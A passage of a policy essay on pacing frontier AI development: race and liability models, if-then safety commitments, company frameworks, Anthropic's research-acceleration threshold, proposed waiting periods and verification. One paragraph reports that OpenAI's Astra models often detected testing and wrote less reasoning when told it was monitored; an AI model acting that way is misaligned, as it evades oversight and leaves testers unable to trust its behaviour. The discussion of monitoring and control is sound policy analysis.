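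The claim about warning shots needs the same qualification, because a disaster could also convince people that AGI is less likely to be safe. If π fell from 90% to 50%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise modestly, from about 11 to 20. Tan accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable.

In the model, the countries wait as long as a planner would want if whoever deploys an AGI that proves unsafe must pay 2D. The liability is twice D because the model contains only two countries. If other people would suffer too, the liability would have to cover their losses. As Tan points out, nobody could pay for the ruin of the world, so the liability would have to be smaller and would deter less.

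Tan suggests that developers post the penalty as a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Under the formula, however, they pay only if the AGI proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance in the example. A deposit they were certain to lose by deploying without a certificate might therefore have the same effect at a tenth of the size, 60 instead of 600. The scheme would still require an authority that both countries obeyed and a test good enough to justify a certificate.

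### Mandatory delays and minimum standards

Companies also race to release products. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose AI gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release takes 70% of the market. In Qi's example, quality reaches 63% of its maximum after one year of development and 86% after two. A firm with no competitor would release after 2.4 years, and a planner who counted the harm to the public would wait 2.64 years. The two competing firms release after 0.38 years, when quality is 32% of its maximum, because each fears releasing second. If a third firm joined and the two losers split the remaining 30% of the market, all three firms would release after about 0.17 years.

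A minimum quality standard solves the problem in this model. If no firm may release below 93%, no firm gains by hurrying. Qi argues that a mandatory delay makes matters worse when a firm has to freeze its AI model while it waits, as a drug company must during official review. Firms would submit their AI models earlier to keep the same release date, with less work done on them.

That prediction doesn't follow from the payoffs in the model. A delay postpones the income of the first firm and of the second by the same amount, so it doesn't change the moment at which jumping ahead becomes worthwhile. The firms should submit after 0.38 years, as before, and release later at the same quality. The table includes both versions:

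| Rule | Release after | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 years | 32% |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 years | 54% |
| Binding promises to wait | 2.40 years | 91% |
| Minimum standard | 2.64 years | 93% |
| Delay of 0.19 years, as Qi predicts | 0.38 years | 17% |
| The same delay, from the model's payoffs | 0.57 years | 32% |

Qi's warning could still be right if, for example, a foreign competitor were exempt from the delay, because firms under the rule would then have to submit earlier to stay ahead of that competitor. Qi also accepts that a delay improves quality if firms can keep working on the model in the meantime. Anyone designing a waiting period, like those proposed in 2026, should therefore decide whether companies may keep making a model safer while they wait.

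Standards require someone to measure safety, which is difficult. The European Union has struggled to write the technical standards for its AI law. If a company can't tell what a standard requires, the standard may in effect be a delay of unknown length.

### Races in which the leader can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan. In their model, two firms that care only about their own profits choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses independently at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

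Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety advances half as fast as a firm can. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. There are then three possibilities:

- If the risk is below 5% a year, the firms can't sustain a slow pace, because each gains by racing.
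- If it is between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing can both last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above 10%, pacing can last and constant racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advances 80% as fast as a firm can, the two limits fall to 2% and 4%.

The size of the disaster matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the leader has some control over the risk. Only the most advanced AI creates danger, so a leader that stops makes everyone safer, including itself, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, if one country holds back, the other still deploys. A firm with a comfortable lead is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's leader, and two firms that are almost level and nearly finished are closer to Tan's countries. But even a leader will keep advancing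 if safety is so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting for it.

A leader that wrongly trusts its rival to slow down may also lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where both outcomes are possible, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced.

But a risk low enough for firms to race can be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits. At the 4% a year they accept, the chance of disaster within ten years is about a third.

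Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a new model only when its maker releases it, a firm can race for some time before anyone responds. With the same figures and an interest rate of 12%, a risk of 5.5% a year sustains pacing only if firms can hide their progress for at most about 17 months. If the risk is 7% a year, pacing can survive up to six and a half years of secrecy. Outside access to companies' internal models is most valuable when the risk is only just high enough to restrain the companies.

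Countries face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models states that can race or pause. In the model, self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium if the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of winning.

### How long an agreement can last

Countries that agree to pause still have to check on each other. Tan expects verification to work well early on, since a country that can see its rival is years from AGI has no need to hurry. Near the end, verification could backfire, because a country that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would therefore combine verification with giving the loser a share of the prize.

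In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an invented scenario to estimate how long such an agreement could last. The follower starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this source shrinks as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, so the leader could pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

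If both countries pause, each may be tempted to advance in secret. The other has to discover this and respond before it is too late. Meanwhile both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the scenario, so a cheat could move faster with every month that passes. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to them:

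| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain by keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

None of these is nearly as long as the five-year pause in "Plan A", a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to stop AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and an agreement that combined cheaper monitoring with safety research should last longer than one with either alone. But the agreement can last only a limited time, because the countries keep adding computing power during the pause. A treaty that also limited the supply of training chips, as Fithian and Holliday's proposal would, could give them much longer to catch a cheat.

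## AI safeguards that tighten when a threshold is crossed

Rivals who won't agree to slow down today may still agree on what they would do if a danger appeared. AI companies do this with if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if an AI model shows a stated capability. These promises protect people only if someone can measure the capability, the safeguard is ready in time, and the company has to act.

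### Promises that depend on a test

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made the best-known case for this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure customers can't easily get it to do so. Without that protection, the developer would have to hold the model back. If no model ever became that capable, the promise would require very little of the developer.

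The launch example shows why people who disagree about the risk could both sign. The safeguard costs 2 and saves 90 if the technology is harmful. Suppose a test can show whether the technology has a dangerous capability, and everyone agrees that the chance of harm is 10% if it does and zero if it doesn't. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the technology has the capability, and a worried person thinks there is a 60% chance. Compared with never using the safeguard, they expect to gain:

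| Policy | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard from the start | −1.55 | 3.4 |
| Safeguard only if the test finds the capability | 0.35 | 4.2 |

Both prefer the conditional promise, although they disagree about how likely it is to take effect. But this preference depends on trusting the test. If the test catches the capability only 70% of the time, the promise is worth only 2.9 to the worried person, who would rather have the safeguard from the start. That person supports the promise only if the test catches the capability at least 81% of the time.

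Some people support such plans despite doubts about pacing AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to specify in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

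### The companies' frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider their models' risks intolerable without further safeguards. The frameworks of the three leading American developers all cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The table uses automated research as the example and describes the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

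| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | AI substantially speeds up AI progress |
| Test | The company's own tests and data, with some outside review | The company's own tests, with some outside testing | "Early warning" tests, meant to give notice before a model reaches the threshold |
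| Response | Security, protection against misuse and a published risk report | Safeguards before release, or during development at a higher threshold | Security, limits on use and a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the firm that wants to sell it.

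The first important thresholds worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice do serious biological harm. Both companies acted before they had proof, as a planner should when a test is imperfect. The safeguards also caused fairly little disruption, since filters that block questions about pathogens affect few customers.

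### Changing the promises

Stopping is much more expensive than filtering, and promises to stop have not lasted as well. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company would still delay development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

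Smaller revisions have come shortly before a threshold took effect. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for such models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI's promises depend partly on its competitors. In April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) omits them when it says OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

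The race models in the previous section give a good reason for clauses that make one company's promise depend on the others'. But if every company's promise has such a clause, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them.

A staged plan should allow for revision, and some of these changes may have been improvements. But the company that would have to pay for a safeguard can also rewrite its commitment just before the safeguard applies, much as the managers Adner and Levinthal describe continued failing projects by changing the goals. A company could reassure outsiders by announcing that any weakening of its safeguards will take effect only after a fixed delay, and never for a model already in training.

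### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when AI's help with the research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the autumn Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster research. On 9 November it published a technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, it told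 investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report assessed a single model while the company's statement to investors was about where its research is heading.

The threshold is hard to measure. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the acceleration, a doubling would mean that AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, which is below the threshold, while a tripling would mean a factor of 2.2, which is above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but someone else could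 read the same numbers as showing that it had not.

Outsiders can't easily check the pace of AI development, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence its evaluators saw was open to several interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

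Acting on an expectation was reasonable, since safeguards have to tighten before the danger arrives. But if METR is right about the July models, almost four months passed between the early warning and the announcement. Companies that take that long to recognise that a threshold has been crossed need to set it well below the level that worries them.

What Anthropic did next doesn't look like an automatic response. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the measures that the company announced on 30 November:

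- It postponed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

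Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met, Anthropic told investors about a training delay of more than a month. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment. These steps may be sensible, but Anthropic chose them and can end them when it likes, so they are weak evidence of whether its threshold would bind the company when stopping was inconvenient.

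### From published plans to a legal speed limit

Anthropic has asked governments for increasingly strict rules. In 2025 it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. California's SB 53, the first of them, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in 2026.

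The evidence for specific dangers was thin at that stage. Amodei later explained that the risks could be foreseen but not their exact form, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real problems. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules.

They also made the companies' own promises partly enforceable, though a company can change the framework it publishes under SB 53 if it discloses the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its main safety policy alongside it. Zvi takes this as a sign that companies may write one set of promises for the law and another that they take seriously.

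In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other dangers. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. He expected biological risks to follow, and thought governments might eventually have to treat the most powerful AI more like nuclear material than like aircraft.

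The FRONTIER Act, a more modest proposal that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress that summer, would turn the main duties of the state laws into federal ones and add an emergency power to shut down AI systems. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi calls it a real attempt but sees several weaknesses. It wouldn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules and put a single Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement, so nobody else could act if that official did nothing. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

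By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He accepted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with China.

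On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and to let the government hold back models whose safeguards haven't kept pace with their capabilities. He also asks Congress for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially. His reason was again partly an expectation that AI, which can't yet build its own successor without people, may soon be able to.

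OpenAI responded within hours with its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people and calls for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. The number is precise but depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step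 reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so nobody else can check them.

Campaigners for a ban would go much further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a bill to pause AI development.

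A conditional ban is also an if-then commitment, but with the default reversed. Under the companies' frameworks, development continues unless a test reveals danger, whereas under the 2025 statement it stops until scientists agree it is safe. The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was for Anthropic's threshold in November.

Amodei's requests responded to real events, but he had not said beforehand which events would justify which request. Whether people see a staged plan working as intended or a company head asking for more each time therefore depends on whether they share his judgement. He could make the next step easier to judge by stating now what evidence would lead him to want a longer waiting period, and what would lead him to drop it.

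### How much time a waiting period buys

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, has estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The table also includes an estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) for a limit on the share of computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable.

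| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% limit on computing for capabilities research | A runaway acceleration of AI progress | About a year |

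A simple calculation shows roughly where the figures for waiting come from. Suppose a new model would raise the speed of research from s₀ to s₁. During a wait of d days, the researchers carry on at the old speed and fall behind by d × (s₁ − s₀) units of work. At the new speed, they need this long to catch up:

delay = d × (1 − s₀/s₁).

If the model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait therefore delays progress by 7 days. When progress comes in many small improvements and each has to wait, the delays add up to about

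total delay = d × ln S,

where S is the factor by which research speeds up between the start of the rule and the milestone, and ln is the natural logarithm. If research becomes 2.7 times faster, the total delay is about as long as the wait. If it becomes 7.4 times faster, the delay is about twice as long. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but its results for a 14-day wait fit this pattern.

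The six-week training delay achieves less because it happens only once and the company's other research continues. By January, Anthropic will presumably have better training methods than it had in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The delay may still help protect the AI model against theft, which is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for it.

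Lifland's estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait rest on two assumptions that he calls generous. One is that the rule starts in January 2027, which is only weeks away. If research had already become 2.7 times faster before the rule began, and would be 7.4 times faster at the milestone, the formula gives half the delay. The other assumption is that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid most of the delay by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant and using each new model immediately.

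The results are also the middle of a wide range, and they depend on a disputed forecast that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. If research speeds up by only 20%, the formula implies that a 90-day wait delays progress by about 16 days. The waiting period therefore resembles an if-then commitment, because it slows progress only a little unless the feared acceleration happens.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the wait he now proposes would add two to five months. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a wait of about seven months would add a year before AI could do most white-collar work. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could reach seven months in stages, but it would have to start early, because the rule gains less time the later it begins.

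In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge limits on computing power to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They think combining the two would be best, since a limit slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

### Those who would stop now

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

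Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international agreement necessary. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks people can build it safely if they take more care. Zvi notes that Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause if every country joined, which would show how much of his objection is about China.

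Short delays may threaten the American lead less than feared. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would have roughly six months' less progress to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

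If those estimates are right, America could accept the delay of a few months that Amodei's waiting period would create, and perhaps a longer one, but it would need an agreement to accept the many years that Lifland wants. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about restraint but doesn't rule out an extraordinary international effort, because political will could change quickly as AI transforms the world. He adds that AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage.

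Others think that stopping would be a mistake even if it were possible. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising but says nobody has defined it well enough to implement. Unless someone works out the details now, he expects policymakers to turn hastily to a flawed version.

### Whether a safety case can carry the decision

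Both Amodei and OpenAI would let a company go ahead once it shows that its safeguards are good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He argues that the arguments would be complicated, the standards would be vague, and everyone involved would be under pressure to keep going. He expects that auditors would approve dangerous models and that companies would then continue with official approval.

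Rodriguez reports that Astra, OpenAI's latest series of models, detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An if-then commitment needs a rule for inconclusive tests, because they are different from tests that find no danger.

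Westover also objects that checking each model before use ignores other dangers. A company with poor security might have its methods stolen before it deploys anything. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work more slowly than expected. This is again a problem of lead time, and a lower threshold would help.

He would prefer blunt limits for now, such as a rule that companies may use only models at least six months old for AI research. An inspector can check a model's age without judging how dangerous it is, so this limit is far easier to apply than a safety case. But it slows harmless research as much as dangerous research, and gives companies no reward for making their models safer.

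In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Westover's colleagues Lifland, Halstead and others had earlier proposed starting with simple limits and moving to a maximum permitted level of risk once independent assessors could measure it. Their example maximum is a 1% existential risk per month for each company, or about 11% over a year, which few people would accept if they believed the number. A much stricter limit would require assessors to tell tiny risks apart, which nobody can do yet.

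### Who sets the pace and who checks it

Some critics object less to the thresholds than to the people who choose them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all suit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually come to control their own regulation.

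This criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. A testing requirement is cheapest for a company that already runs the tests, but a waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices than the present six weeks. Amodei has said that it held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

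Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, but the rise doesn't prove this, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes.

Karpf's doubts about resident evaluators are harder to answer. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them in banks and regulators can impose large fines. An evaluator at an AI company has neither form of support, and may hope for a job there at several times the salary. METR reduces this conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing payment, although AI companies let it use their models for free. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, and Zvi reports that evaluators are not getting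 the full employee-like access that companies promised.

Karpf wrote in September, when Anthropic's commitment was voluntary. By November Amodei was asking Congress to make such access compulsory, to give the government power to block models, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. That answers part of the objection, but until Congress passes such a law, the companies still set their own thresholds and decide when they have met them.

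The 14-day wait shows how little outsiders can verify at present. Nobody outside Anthropic knows when it finishes training a model or what its researchers do with the model afterwards. Safety and security research is exempt, so the company can keep making a model safer while it waits, but it also decides which projects count as safety research. The New Indian Express compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering customers' questions.

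Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Deciding which jobs improve capabilities would still involve some judgement, and a company might try to hide computing power from the auditor. The same logs could record when each model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve another model. If the law required companies to record both dates, an auditor could check whether a company had observed a waiting period of 14 or 90 days without having to decide how dangerous the model was.
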